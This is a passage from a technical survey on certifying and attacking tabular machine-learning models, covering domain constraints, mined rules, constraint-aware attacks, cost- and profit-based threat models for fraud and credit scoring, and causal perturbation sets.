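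Excluding implausible rows is riskier than excluding impossible ones. Khouna and colleagues let the user add an isolation forest, a set of random trees that detects outliers because unusual rows end up alone after only a few splits. The solver follows the new row through these trees just as it does through the model, and rejects it if its outlier score is too high. This makes sense for advice to an applicant, who wouldn't want to be told to acquire a very unusual financial history. In a certificate, the same rule excludes real but unusual applicants from the check, along with any manipulated row that looks unusual.

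Unusual rows are also where a model is likely to be wrong. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) uses a solver to check models that predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes, based on 7,291 sites around Christchurch. Its rules constrain the model's predictions, whereas a domain constraint defines which rows can exist. Under one rule, the model should not predict movement at a site more than 2.5 km from the nearest free face (an open slope such as a river bank) with shaking below 0.35 g. Only 4 training sites meet that condition and none of them moved, yet a boosted-tree model with 82.5% accuracy violates the rule. An isolation forest might well have classed such sites as outliers and excluded them from the check, hiding the error.

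### Rules mined from data

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and a wide table may need hundreds. *CaFA* mines them automatically as denial constraints, each of which lists comparisons that can't all be true for a pair of rows. Its mining program, FastADC, searches the training data for these constraints. It accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training data break it, so that a few malformed rows don't eliminate a useful rule. To save time, it compares each column only with the same column in the other row.

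The researchers then rank the rules, preferring those that are short, well supported by the data and rarely broken. They keep the best 5,000 and pair each with one training row, which turns it into a condition on a single new row. For example, a web address with at most 30 characters can't have more than 40 digits. This form is convenient for a tree verifier because such a rule usually removes one box-shaped region, and the solver constraint is a choice between thresholds, here length > 30 or digits ≤ 40.

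The researchers tested the rules in two ways on data from a bank's marketing campaign. They counted how many real test rows obeyed every rule in a set. They also altered real rows to break one of four hand-written rules and counted how many of these false rows the mined set caught. (The paper calls these figures completeness and soundness, terms that have other meanings for verifiers.) The last set below comes from an older method, Valiant's algorithm, which keeps only rules that every training row obeys.

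| Rule set | Number of rules | Real rows that obey all rules | False rows caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mined set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Chosen mined set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Large mined set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The researchers chose the set with the best balance between the two figures. That is reasonable for an attack, but a certificate needs a different choice. Accepting a false row can at most cause a false alarm, whereas the certificate wrongly leaves out every real row that breaks a rule. The set of 100 rules is therefore better for a certificate than the chosen set, though the 0.9% of real rows it excludes would still have to be explained.

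On the other two datasets, the chosen rules accept 95.4% of real phishing-detection rows and 84.7% of the rows in Adult, so about 15% of Adult rows break at least one rule. Each rule is allowed a failure rate of 1%, and the failures add up across 5,000 rules. These rates come from unaltered rows, and rows with errors or forged entries may break the rules more often.

Hand-written rules can be wrong too. One of the four rules for the bank data requires every student to be single and at most 35, but 0.2% of the rows break it. A certificate that relied on this rule would not cover a married 40-year-old student, for example.

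Mined rules can still be useful as suggestions. In the phishing data, one rule was that an address can't contain more digits than characters, which is true by definition. A person who knows the data could keep rules like this one and discard those that only describe a tendency.

### What the mined rules did for attacks

The *CaFA* attack on neural networks has two stages. The first changes the row step by step to fool the network, keeping whole numbers whole and categories valid, and moving each numeric column by at most a thirtieth of its range. The second uses a solver to make the row obey the mined rules while changing as few columns as possible. The comparison below is with PGD, the standard gradient attack on image models.

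| Dataset | PGD: predictions wrong | PGD: wrong, and rules obeyed | CaFA: predictions wrong | CaFA: wrong, and rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% | 0.3% | 78.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank | 100% | 4.9% | 54.5% | 28.4% |
| Adult | 100% | 3.5% | 72.6% | 32.5% |

PGD's 100% success rate means little because its budget was practically unlimited. The success rates also count all test rows, including the 5% to 14% that the networks misclassify without any attack. Even so, the last column shows that many wrong predictions remain after the solver removes every rule violation.

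The success rate depends on the rules. On the bank data, the attack succeeded on about 78% of rows with a small set of rules and about 30% with a larger set close to the chosen one. Part of this drop is justified, because the larger set blocks more impossible rows. But it also blocks real rows, so a network can look safer because the rules forbid rows on which it fails.

The researchers also tried to build the attacks by hand from 11 real phishing sites, using the altered rows as recipes. One recipe required an address one character longer with one digit fewer, and an email function, which the researchers hid in code that never runs. At best, about 55% of the sites escaped the detector. Using the mined rules worked no better than changing as few columns as possible, because the rules missed subtler relations, such as that the shares of two kinds of link can't add up to more than 100%. The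 rules only compare values of the same column, so they can't express a sum.

### Attacks that treat a rule as a penalty

Other attacks let the user write the rules and then turn each into a penalty, a number that is 0 when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For "open ≤ total", the penalty can be max(0, open − total). For an equation such as total = open + closed, it is the absolute difference between the two sides. An if-then rule such as "if the address contains 'http', it contains a slash" holds when either the number of 'http's is 0 or the number of slashes is at least 1, so its penalty is the smaller of the penalties for those two conditions.

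The attack called CAPGD subtracts the penalties from the quantity it tries to maximise,

(model's error) − (sum of the penalties),

and repairs the row after each step. A second attack, MOEVA, breeds a population of altered rows and selects those that do best on error, distance and penalties. It needs no gradient, which helps with rules that have none. Simonetto and colleagues run both in sequence, with the slower MOEVA handling the rows on which CAPGD failed.

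Their benchmark covers more than 200 neural networks on five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Columns | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | credit scoring | 28 | 9, non-linear |
| URL | phishing detection | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 |
| CTU | botnet detection | 756 | 360 |
| Malware | malware detection | 24,222 | 7 |

The L2 budget is 0.5, and the attack targets only correctly classified rows of the critical class, such as phishing pages. An altered row that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. The figures below are for networks not specially trained to resist attacks.

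| Dataset and network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, attack ignores the rules | Accuracy, attack obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| WiDS, TabTransformer | 75.5% | 74.6% | 45.9% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

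On the credit data, the attack that ignores the rules didn't lower the accuracy of any of the three networks, because it produced no valid row that fooled them. A lender who relied on this attack would have picked TabTransformer, even though STG withstands valid attacks far better.

An exact verifier that ignores the rules searches a larger set of rows, so it can raise false alarms about rows that cannot exist, but it never overestimates the model's robustness. An attack that ignores the rules can make the model appear more robust than it is, because it searches rows that the scoring then rejects.

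Two other features of the benchmark can raise its scores. It measures accuracy on one class only, so a network that always predicts that class gets 100%. On the intensive-care data, one TabNet trained with synthetic rows predicted death for every patient and scored 100% under attack, with an overall accuracy of 9.0%. Also, if the budget of 0.5 applies to one-hot columns on their usual 0-to-1 scale, the attack cannot change any category, because a switch has an L2 distance of 1.41.

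Unlike a verifier's certificate, a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. In the malware results, all five networks kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. But they also describe the dataset as hard to attack, because most of its 24,222 columns appear in every rule. The attack may have failed because the networks are robust or because valid changes are hard to find, and accuracy would be high in either case.

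The low scores don't have this ambiguity, since each successful attack is a valid row that the model misclassifies. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found similarly low scores for tabular foundation models, a newer type of large network trained in advance on synthetic tables. These models classify a new row by taking labelled rows from the user's table as input, without further training. Under the same combined attack and budget, two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, kept 8.5% and 10.2% accuracy on the credit data, compared with 52.6% for STG.

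The researchers didn't use *CaFA* because its mining program can't handle the number of constraints in these datasets. They also tried a defence that replaces some of the labelled rows with attacked ones, and it raised one model's accuracy on the credit data from 9.9% to 41.2%. The 41.2% figure is only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy.

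## Setting the budget by who can change a column and at what cost

Rules about valid rows exclude impossible changes, but they don't show which of the possible changes a fraudster would bother to make. A norm ball allows any change within a set distance of the original row. A distance limit suits images, because an altered photograph has to get past a person looking at it, but few people look at payment records that way. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a detector that reads the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Raising the amount from 200 to 2,000 dollars is a large change, but its size doesn't matter to a fraudster whose payment goes through. She is limited by the money and effort that a change takes.

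A smaller change can even cost more than a larger one. For a table of home-loan applications, the same researchers assigned a cost of 10 cents to changing a yes/no email column, which is a scaled distance of 1. They also priced "piggybacking", in which someone with a good credit record shares an account for a fee. They assumed that each deal costs 10,000 dollars and moves the buyer's credit score halfway to its maximum of 1. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 then costs 10,000 dollars, so a ball of radius 0.05 includes this change but not the 10-cent one. Moving from 0.50 to 0.55 covers the same distance but costs about 1,500 dollars.

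Better scaling doesn't fix this. *CaFA* measures an attack's cost by its largest standardized change and the number of columns it alters, and its successful attacks altered 15% to 30% of the columns. Attacks with the same measurements could cost ten cents or thousands of dollars to carry out. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) lists feature cost among the things that attacks on tables must account for, but makes no claim from its own experiments about which changes a person could carry out.

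### Distance replaced by price

A cost function c(x, x′) gives the price of turning row x into row x′. It is 0 only if nothing changes, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it. Most work assumes that prices add up across columns:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′).

The perturbation set for a budget ε then contains every permitted row with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, and r* becomes the smallest c(x, x′) among permitted changes that flip the label.

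The box method for a single tree needs little change. For each leaf, the verifier finds the lowest-cost permitted value of each column within the leaf's interval and adds up the costs. r* is the smallest total among leaves with a different label. For an ensemble, the budget adds one constraint to the solver. If every unit of a column costs the same in both directions, the budget is an L1 ball after each column is multiplied by its cost per unit.

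Suppose a lender has refused an applicant and worries that she will game the score. She has 250 euros. She can close up to two credit cards, at 50 each, and wait up to six months before reapplying, at 30 a month. A rented address in a better postcode costs 200. She can't change her age. These options give 42 combinations, including doing nothing, and 23 of them cost 250 euros or less.

On the scaled table, the number of cards runs from 0 to 10, the months since her last missed payment from 0 to 72, and age from 18 to 88. The postcode column holds 0 or 1.

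| Change | Price in euros | Largest scaled change | In the ball of radius 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 3 months | 90 | 0.042 | Yes |
| Close one card | 50 | 0.10 | No |
| Wait 6 months | 180 | 0.083 | No |
| Close two cards, wait 5 months | 250 | 0.20 | No |
| New address, close one card | 250 | 1 | No |
| New address, wait 1 month | 230 | 1 | No |
| Close two cards, wait 6 months | 280 (too expensive) | 0.20 | No |

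The ball contains only three of the 22 affordable changes: waiting one, two or three months. It also contains rows in which she is three years younger, a change she cannot make at any price. A radius of 0.20 would cover the two cards, but it would also allow her age to change by 14 years and would still exclude the new address.

A box with its own width for each column is better because it can hold her age fixed and only let the months increase. But it contains all 42 combinations because it can't limit the total cost.

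Suppose the lender's scorecard awards 4 points for each closed card, 1 for each month and 5 for the better postcode, and the applicant is 12 points short. No change within the ball gains her more than 5.85 points, even counting fractions of cards, so the certificate at 0.05 is valid. She can still get the loan for 220 euros by closing two cards and waiting four months. If she were 15 points short, her cheapest route would be to move to the better postcode, close both cards and wait two months, for 360 euros. The certificate at 250 euros would then hold, but a check of the whole box would fail because the box allows up to 19 points.

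### Training trees against cost boxes

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds costs into the training of tree ensembles. (The lead author, Yizheng Chen, is not the Chen behind the verification method in earlier sections.) An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each column as negligible, low, medium or high. The rating reflects the money a change would take, the damage it would do to the attack and the suspicion it would arouse. For example, removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Each rating corresponds to a share of the column's range, so a value x may move anywhere from x − l to x + h, where l and h can differ.

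An ordinary training program tries many thresholds for each column and keeps the one that best separates the classes. The cost-aware program first finds the rows that an attacker could push across a threshold η, those between η − h and η + l. With n such rows, there are 2ⁿ ways to divide them between the two sides, too many to try. The program therefore takes the rows one at a time, puts each on the side that makes the split worse, and keeps the threshold that gives the best split under these placements. In the researchers' six-row example, the ordinary threshold classifies every row correctly, but only 66.6% under attack. The robust threshold classifies 83.3% correctly with or without an attack.

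The case study is spam link detection on Twitter, with 186,526 malicious and 236,146 benign tweets and 25 columns about the links, servers and accounts. Lowering the average number of domains on each landing server is expensive because the spammer has to rent more "bulletproof" servers, whose operators tolerate malicious content. Raising it costs almost nothing. Posting more tweets has a medium cost because it draws attention to the account.

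The researchers trained 19 models with different box widths and compared them with an ordinary model and three models trained against uniform L-infinity balls, using the robust method from the diabetes example. An exact solver then found the lowest-cost evasion of each model under several lists of column costs. List 1 assigns costs of 1, 2 and 4 to moving a negligible-, low- or medium-cost column across its whole range, and forbids changes to high-cost columns. List 2 allows changes to all four kinds of column, at costs of 1, 2, 3 and 3.

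| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cheapest evasion, list 1 | Average cheapest evasion, list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Uniform ball, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Uniform ball, 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Uniform ball, 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Cost boxes, model M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
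| Cost boxes, model M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Cost boxes, model M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 0.109 | 0.090 |

These costs are relative, not in dollars. With a budget of 0.090 on list 2, an attacker can move one negligible-cost column by 9% of its range or one medium-cost column by 3%.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues correctly emphasise that their best model, M2 on list 1, is 10.6 times as expensive to evade as the ordinary one. They also correctly point out that M6 beats the uniform model at 0.03 on accuracy, false positives and evasion price. But the two wider uniform balls produced models that are more expensive to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware ones, on all four of the researchers' price lists. So robustness to a uniform ball did carry over to cost-aware attackers here. It came with lower accuracy and more false alarms, though the gap narrows at the wider settings. M13 and the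 uniform model at 0.05 are equally accurate, and the uniform one is harder to evade but flags more benign tweets.

The cost-aware models use a new training algorithm as well as new boxes, so the comparison also changes two things at once. With uniform balls alone, that algorithm raised the average evasion distance by a factor of 1.25 on four benchmark datasets. The spam experiments include no uniform model trained with the new algorithm, so part of M6's lead over the uniform model at 0.03 may come from the algorithm rather than the costs.

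Wider boxes didn't reliably give more protection either. In the group that includes M6, widening the boxes from 9% to 30% of the range for negligible-cost columns, and in proportion for the others, lowered the evasion price on list 2 from 0.090 to 0.044.

### Attackers who want a profit

A box limits each column separately, but an attacker pays for all her changes together, and some successes are worth more to her than others. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso therefore add a gain g(x′), the money that a successful altered row brings in, and define the attack's utility as

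u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If she can't change the gain g(x), each row gets its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. The applicant who must spend 220 euros to get past the scorecard, and who never intends to repay, would profit by at least 100 euros on any loan of 320 euros or more.

Their attack tries every change to a single column, makes the one that raises the model's score most per dollar, and repeats this until the label flips or the budget runs out. It doesn't need gradients, so it works on trees. The researchers compared it with a slower search that finds the cheapest way to flip the label. Across all models, the median attack cost the minimum and the average cost 1.8 times that, but some cost over 100 times it.

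The researchers took prices from online black markets where they could and otherwise estimated them.

| Dataset | Examples of prices, in dollars | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot (is the account a bot?) | 0.025 for likes per tweet, 2 for tweets posted | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS (is the card payment fraudulent?) | 0.10 for device type, 0.20 for email domain, 20 for card type | Amount of the payment |
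| HomeCredit (will the applicant repay?) | 1 per dollar of extra income, 10 for a phone number, 100 for car ownership, 1,000 for a forged diploma | Amount of the loan |

On the payments data, a budget of 10 dollars flipped 45.3% of the correctly classified rows, averaged over three undefended models. A budget of 30 dollars flipped 56.6%, and an unlimited budget flipped 68.2%. On the bot accounts, an unlimited budget flipped 87.0%, but only 21.6% of the attacks earned back their cost. A robustness figure that ignores gain would give equal weight to all of the 87%.

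The defence adversarially trains neural networks on attacked rows that stay within the budget. To keep training fast, it relaxes the set of rows within the budget to a weighted L1 ball, where every switch within a categorical column costs the same as the cheapest one. The ball contains every row within the budget, along with some that are over budget or impossible.

A simple baseline for comparison is a model with every column the attacker can change blanked out. Its output can't depend on those columns, so it is safe at any budget and needs no verifier. On the bot accounts, it reached 77.3% accuracy against 77.5% for the full model, so hardening could add almost nothing. The loss was larger on the payments (68.5% against 75.5%) and the home loans (55.6% against 68.0%). Even so, hardening the payments model against a 30-dollar budget lowered its accuracy so much that the blanked model was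 the better choice.

Hardening against a fixed budget worked when the attacker spent no more than the assumed amount. When the assumed budget was 10 dollars and the attacker had 1,000, she made a large profit. Attackers who weighed cost against gain were harder to stop. On the home loans, fixed-budget hardening hardly helped against them, and the model hardened at 4,000 dollars let them earn more than the undefended one. A fixed budget gives small and large loans the same protection, though an attacker can justify spending much more on a large one. Hardening with a separate budget for each row did better against profit-seekers and about as well against attackers with fixed budgets. The advantage was less clear when the attacker could also change the gain by raising the payment amount. Hardening still helped, but models hardened against more attackers weren't consistently safer.

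### Placing categories by the price of switching

Giving every switch between categories the price of the cheapest one discards useful information. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found yahoo.com addresses on sale for 0.12 dollars. They estimated that an earthlink.net address costs 50 dollars, because it requires a subscription with an internet provider, and noted that new users can't get an rr.com address at all. A fraudster is therefore unlikely to have one of the expensive domains, and a model can safely use them as a sign of honesty. They give each categorical column a matrix with the price of every switch, which is infinite for impossible switches. In a dataset of credit card purchases, changing the merchant's city costs 0.10 dollars per kilometre, a rough estimate of the travel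 fare.

They then train a neural network whose first layer is an embedding with one vector per category. Training alternates between adjusting the rest of the network on unaltered rows and adjusting the embedding on rows attacked within the budget. The second step penalises cheap switches that increase the model's error, so categories that an attacker can swap cheaply tend to end up close together, while those that are expensive to swap can stay apart.

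Trees can't use this closeness directly, since a tree can split between two vectors however near they are. The method therefore merges vectors that are closer than a threshold into their average and trains trees on the result with an ordinary library. On a table of bank-account applications, merging raised the accuracy of boosted stumps under attack from 48.3% to 70.9% and lowered their accuracy on unaltered rows from 74.9% to 71.6%.

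Merging also gives a guarantee, though the paper doesn't present it as one. Two email domains with the same merged vector are the same input to the trees, so switching between them can't change any prediction. The guarantee covers only switches within a merged group. Distances between the remaining vectors aren't in dollars, so a radius in the embedding space still can't serve as a budget.

The table compares these models with forests trained against a uniform L-infinity ball and with stumps trained against an L1 ball. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered rows, then accuracy under attack.

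| Model | Card payments, 10-dollar budget | Bank accounts, 1-dollar budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ordinary | 83.6%, 48.0% | 72.3%, 42.8% |
| Random forest, L-infinity training | 69.0%, 69.0% | 61.3%, 61.3% |
| Random forest, merged embedding | 81.0%, 81.0% | 65.8%, 65.8% |
| Boosted stumps, ordinary | 66.9%, 44.7% | 74.1%, 46.8% |
| Boosted stumps, L1 training | 52.4%, 11.1% | 64.8%, 33.5% |
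| Boosted stumps, merged embedding | 66.3%, 66.3% | 68.1%, 67.7% |

As on the spam data, L-infinity training protected the forests against a cost-aware attacker. They lost no accuracy under attack, but they lost 11 to 15 points on unaltered rows, compared with 3 to 7 for the merged embedding. L1 training left the stumps easier to attack than no defence. The merged embedding helped less on the credit card purchases with a 100-dollar budget, where it raised the accuracy of boosted stumps under attack from 70.9% to 71.4%.

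### A uniform ball on peer-to-peer loans

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, consider who can change a column but not what the change costs. They use 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending website where individuals fund one another's loans. Their attacks may change six columns: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, the share of that credit in use, the loan's purpose and the zip code. All other columns, including the interest rate, stay fixed.

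Three of the four attacks follow the model's gradient. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes many small ones, and DeepFool searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary. These three probably change only the four numeric columns, since the researchers write that they never produce fractional categories. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, sets some numbers to their minimum or maximum and swaps categories.

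The FGSM and PGD attacks use a radius of 0.1 after min-max scaling. Recorded incomes run from 0 to 8.7 million dollars, so on the raw range the radius would allow a change of 870,000 dollars. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling but don't report the cut-offs. If the highest remaining income were 250,000 dollars, the radius would allow a change of 25,000 dollars. Without the cut-offs, readers can't tell how large a lie about income the models were tested against.

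The table shows the share of actual defaulters that one of their models, a transformer, recognised.

| Training rows | Unaltered test rows | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| 20% attacked with FGSM | 68.4% | 94.5% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| 20% attacked with a mixture | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The model hardened with FGSM caught 68.4% of defaulters who applied honestly and 94.5% of those who cheated. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the chosen columns by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. They use the attacks to make defaulters look like good borrowers, so the shift itself identifies a defaulter. An applicant who exaggerates her income by some other amount may not show this shift, and the same model caught only 64.6% of defaulters under DeepFool, whose changes vary in size. The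 mixture gave the most even results, and the researchers found a similar pattern on loans from a second platform, Prosper.

They call their attacks "stylised approximations" of manipulation that don't fully represent feasibility, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. They recommend that later work use budgeted changes and rules about which way a column can move. They also warn that results from a curated subset of one platform's loans may not hold for other lenders or periods. The study offers no certificates, so its figures are upper limits on robustness, even within the ball.

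### When the prices are guesses

Anyone who writes a price list has to guess. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso put the forged diploma at 1,000 dollars and the piggybacking deal at 10,000 "for the sake of an example". They say their main limitation is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's aims, prices, budget and gain, and the 2023 paper on embeddings treats the effect of wrong prices as out of scope. Prices also differ between people. Someone who already owns a second card pays nothing to use it, and a gang that buys one forged payslip template can spread the cost over hundreds of applications.

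A radius is also a guess about how hard each column is to change, but a less visible one. A uniform ball treats changing income by a twentieth of its range as exactly as easy as changing age by a twentieth of its range, which nobody would assume if they had to rate each column explicitly.

The defender also doesn't need the exact prices. If every price on her list is at or below the true one, every row the attacker can really afford is also affordable at the listed prices, so a certificate for those prices covers it. A lender who thinks a new address costs between 100 and 200 euros should therefore use 100. However, lower prices bring more rows into the set, so more certificates fail. If every change is free, only a model that is insensitive to the changeable columns can pass. The argument applies only to proofs. Hardening a model against an attacker with lower prices guarantees nothing,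 and the wider boxes on the spam data show that it can backfire.

Reporting results at many budgets also helps when every price is wrong by the same factor. Such an error is equivalent to changing the budget, so a curve of certified accuracy against budget already contains the right figure. Djilani and colleagues found that the size of the budget drastically changes the measured robustness of tabular models, which makes a figure at one budget hard to interpret. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues plot such curves for their hardened networks. On the card payments, accuracy drops steeply for budgets below one dollar, stays level until the attacker can afford the more expensive email domains, and then drops again.

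A curve doesn't help if only some of the prices are wrong, so the lender also has to vary them one at a time. For the applicant who is 15 points short, the cheapest successful change costs 360 euros if changing the address costs 200, and 260 euros if it costs 100. The certificate at 250 euros holds as long as changing the address costs more than 90 euros.

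## Columns that affect one another, and changes that should alter the prediction

A radius and a list of weights for individual changes both treat columns as if they change independently. But a raise also lowers a borrower's debt-to-income ratio, and over time it will probably increase her savings. The ratio's link to income is definitional, because the ratio is debt divided by income. The link between income and savings is causal, because a change in income leads to a change in savings. Definitional links hold exactly, but people have to estimate causal links and may get them wrong.

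A borrower with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 10,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25. If her income rises to 50,000, the ratio must fall to 0.20. If the income column runs from 0 to 200,000 and the ratio column from 0 to 1, both changes are 0.05 after scaling, and a ball of radius 0.05 just contains the new row. For a borrower who earns 20,000 and owes 10,000, the same raise lowers the ratio from 0.50 to 0.33, a scaled change of 0.17, so a ball of radius 0.05 does not contain the new row. Both balls also contain rows that no correct calculation produces. The first, for example, contains a row with an income of 50,000, a debt of 10,000 and a ratio of 0.25.

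Giving a solver the formula for the ratio removes the impossible rows but still leaves out the raise. To include it, the engineer has to set widths only for income and debt and calculate the ratio from them. The ratio's range can then be very uneven. If the second borrower's income may move by 10,000 in either direction, her ratio can fall to 0.33 or rise to 1.00.

### A ball around the causes

A structural causal model has one equation per column, which computes the column's value from its direct causes and a term for everything the table doesn't record. In the simplest kind, the two parts add up:

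Vᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Vᵢ) + Uᵢ.

The U terms are usually assumed to be independent of one another. In a model of the loan table, savings might equal 0.2 times income plus a personal term, which is high for a thrifty person. An applicant with an income of 60,000 euros and savings of 15,000 then has a personal term of 3,000.

The model predicts the effects of an intervention, which is a change imposed from outside. A hard intervention fixes a column at a value and cuts it off from its own causes. An additive intervention shifts the column and leaves every equation in force. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) uses additive interventions to study advice to refused applicants. If the applicant's income is raised by 10,000, her savings rise by 2,000 as a result. Dividing by the column ranges, 200,000 for income and 20,000 for savings, gives scaled changes of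 0.05 and 0.10. The income change alone stays within a ball of radius 0.05, but the resulting change in savings takes the row outside it.

*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) instead converts the row into its underlying causal terms, here an income of 60,000 and a personal term of 3,000, and puts the ball around those. It then uses the equations to turn every point in the ball back into a row. If each term may move by 0.05 of its column's range, income can change by 10,000 and the personal term by 1,000.

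| Income | Savings in the ordinary ball | Savings in the causal set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 14,000 to 16,000 | 12,000 to 14,000 |
| 60,000 | 14,000 to 16,000 | 14,000 to 16,000 |
| 70,000 | 14,000 to 16,000 | 16,000 to 18,000 |

The ordinary ball and the causal set have the same area, but half of each lies outside the other, so a certificate can hold for one and fail for the other. Suppose a tree refuses applicants with savings below 13,500. The ordinary certificate at 0.05 is valid because savings in the ball stay at 14,000 or more, but a pay cut of 10,000 would lower the applicant's savings to 13,000, and the tree would refuse her. Now suppose a model refuses anyone whose savings are less than a fifth of income plus 1,500. The ordinary ball includes an income of 70,000 with savings of 14,000, which the model refuses. The model refuses no row in the causal set, because the personal term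 there never drops below 2,000.

A solver can check the causal set exactly if the equations are linear. The box method has to check a larger set, with savings from 12,000 to 18,000 at every income, so it raises false alarms.

Categorical columns need separate treatment, since nobody can shift "female" by 0.05. Ehyaei and colleagues are mainly concerned with sensitive attributes, such as gender, that should not affect a decision. For each value of the attribute they compute the applicant's counterpart, the row that the equations give if only that attribute had been different. In their loan data the equation for income includes gender, so the counterpart has a different income and, through it, different savings. The causal set is the union of the numeric sets around all the counterparts. If a change of category has a distance of its own, it uses up part of the radius Δ:

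remaining radius = √(Δ² − (distance between the categories)²).

With Δ = 0.05 and a distance of 0.03, the numeric terms may still move by 0.04. The distance between genders is set to 0, so the counterparts are in the set at any radius. That makes sense as a fairness requirement, but a lender should not expect to see these changes. At a small radius, all the other categories stay fixed, as they do in an ordinary ball over one-hot columns.

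### Training against the causal set

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the idea with a training method, CAPIFY, that penalises a network for errors on an applicant's counterparts and for sensitivity to small numeric changes. They compared it with ordinary training and with adversarial training against a plain ball, using 100 random seeds. The datasets included Adult, the income table from earlier sections, and COMPAS, which holds criminal records for predicting reoffending. They also included Loan, a semi-synthetic dataset where savings depend on income, and a linear dataset where one binary attribute influences two numeric columns.

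| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Rows whose label changes within the causal set (radius 0.05) | The same, numeric changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 80% | 21% | 4% |
| Adult | Plain ball | 80% | 22% | 4% |
| Adult | CAPIFY | 78% | 7% | 5% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68% | 21% | 4% |
| COMPAS | Plain ball | 68% | 18% | 4% |
| COMPAS | CAPIFY | 63% | 6% | 4% |
| Loan | Ordinary | 85% | 35% | 23% |
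| Loan | Plain ball | 81% | 27% | 16% |
| Loan | CAPIFY | 70% | 22% | 14% |
| Linear | Ordinary | 68% | 44% | 18% |
| Linear | Plain ball | 59% | 90% | 26% |
| Linear | CAPIFY | 62% | 19% | 9% |

On the two real tables, the whole improvement comes from the counterparts. Numeric changes flipped about 4% of rows both before and after, so these results support the method as a way to make a model fairer but provide little evidence about numeric robustness. On the loan data, the method did reduce the share of rows that numeric changes flipped, but accuracy fell by 15 points. Plain-ball training achieved most of that reduction with a loss of 4 points. Plain-ball training can also do harm, since on the linear data it doubled the share of rows that the causal set could flip.

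None of these figures is a certificate. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that their training method has no theoretical guarantee. They also measured robustness with the same causal model they used in training. For Adult and COMPAS, they built that model on a causal graph from earlier research, and the test can't reveal an error in that graph.

### If the causal model is mistaken

If savings rise by 35 cents for each extra euro instead of 20, the raise takes the applicant's savings to 18,500. That is outside the causal set, so the certificate does not cover it. Allowing the personal term to move by 1,000 covers the raise only if the true coefficient is at most 0.3.

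An error in the direction of the link can do more damage. Income and savings may be correlated only because both tend to rise with age, in which case a raise doesn't affect savings. The real row after the raise then has an income of 70,000 and savings of 15,000. The ordinary ball contains this row but the causal set doesn't, so the causal certificate gives less protection here than the ordinary one.

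Even a correct causal model describes only some of the realistic changes. Lying about income doesn't change an applicant's savings, and neither does a clerk's typing error. A real raise takes months to increase savings, so a lender may see the row before the effect appears. The causal set suits real changes whose effects have had time to appear, while a box with a separate width for each column suits errors and lies. A lender who expects both can certify the row against each set. If both certificates hold, the label is the same across both sets, since both contain the original row. Neither set includes a real raise combined with a lie about savings.

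### When the right answer changes inside the ball

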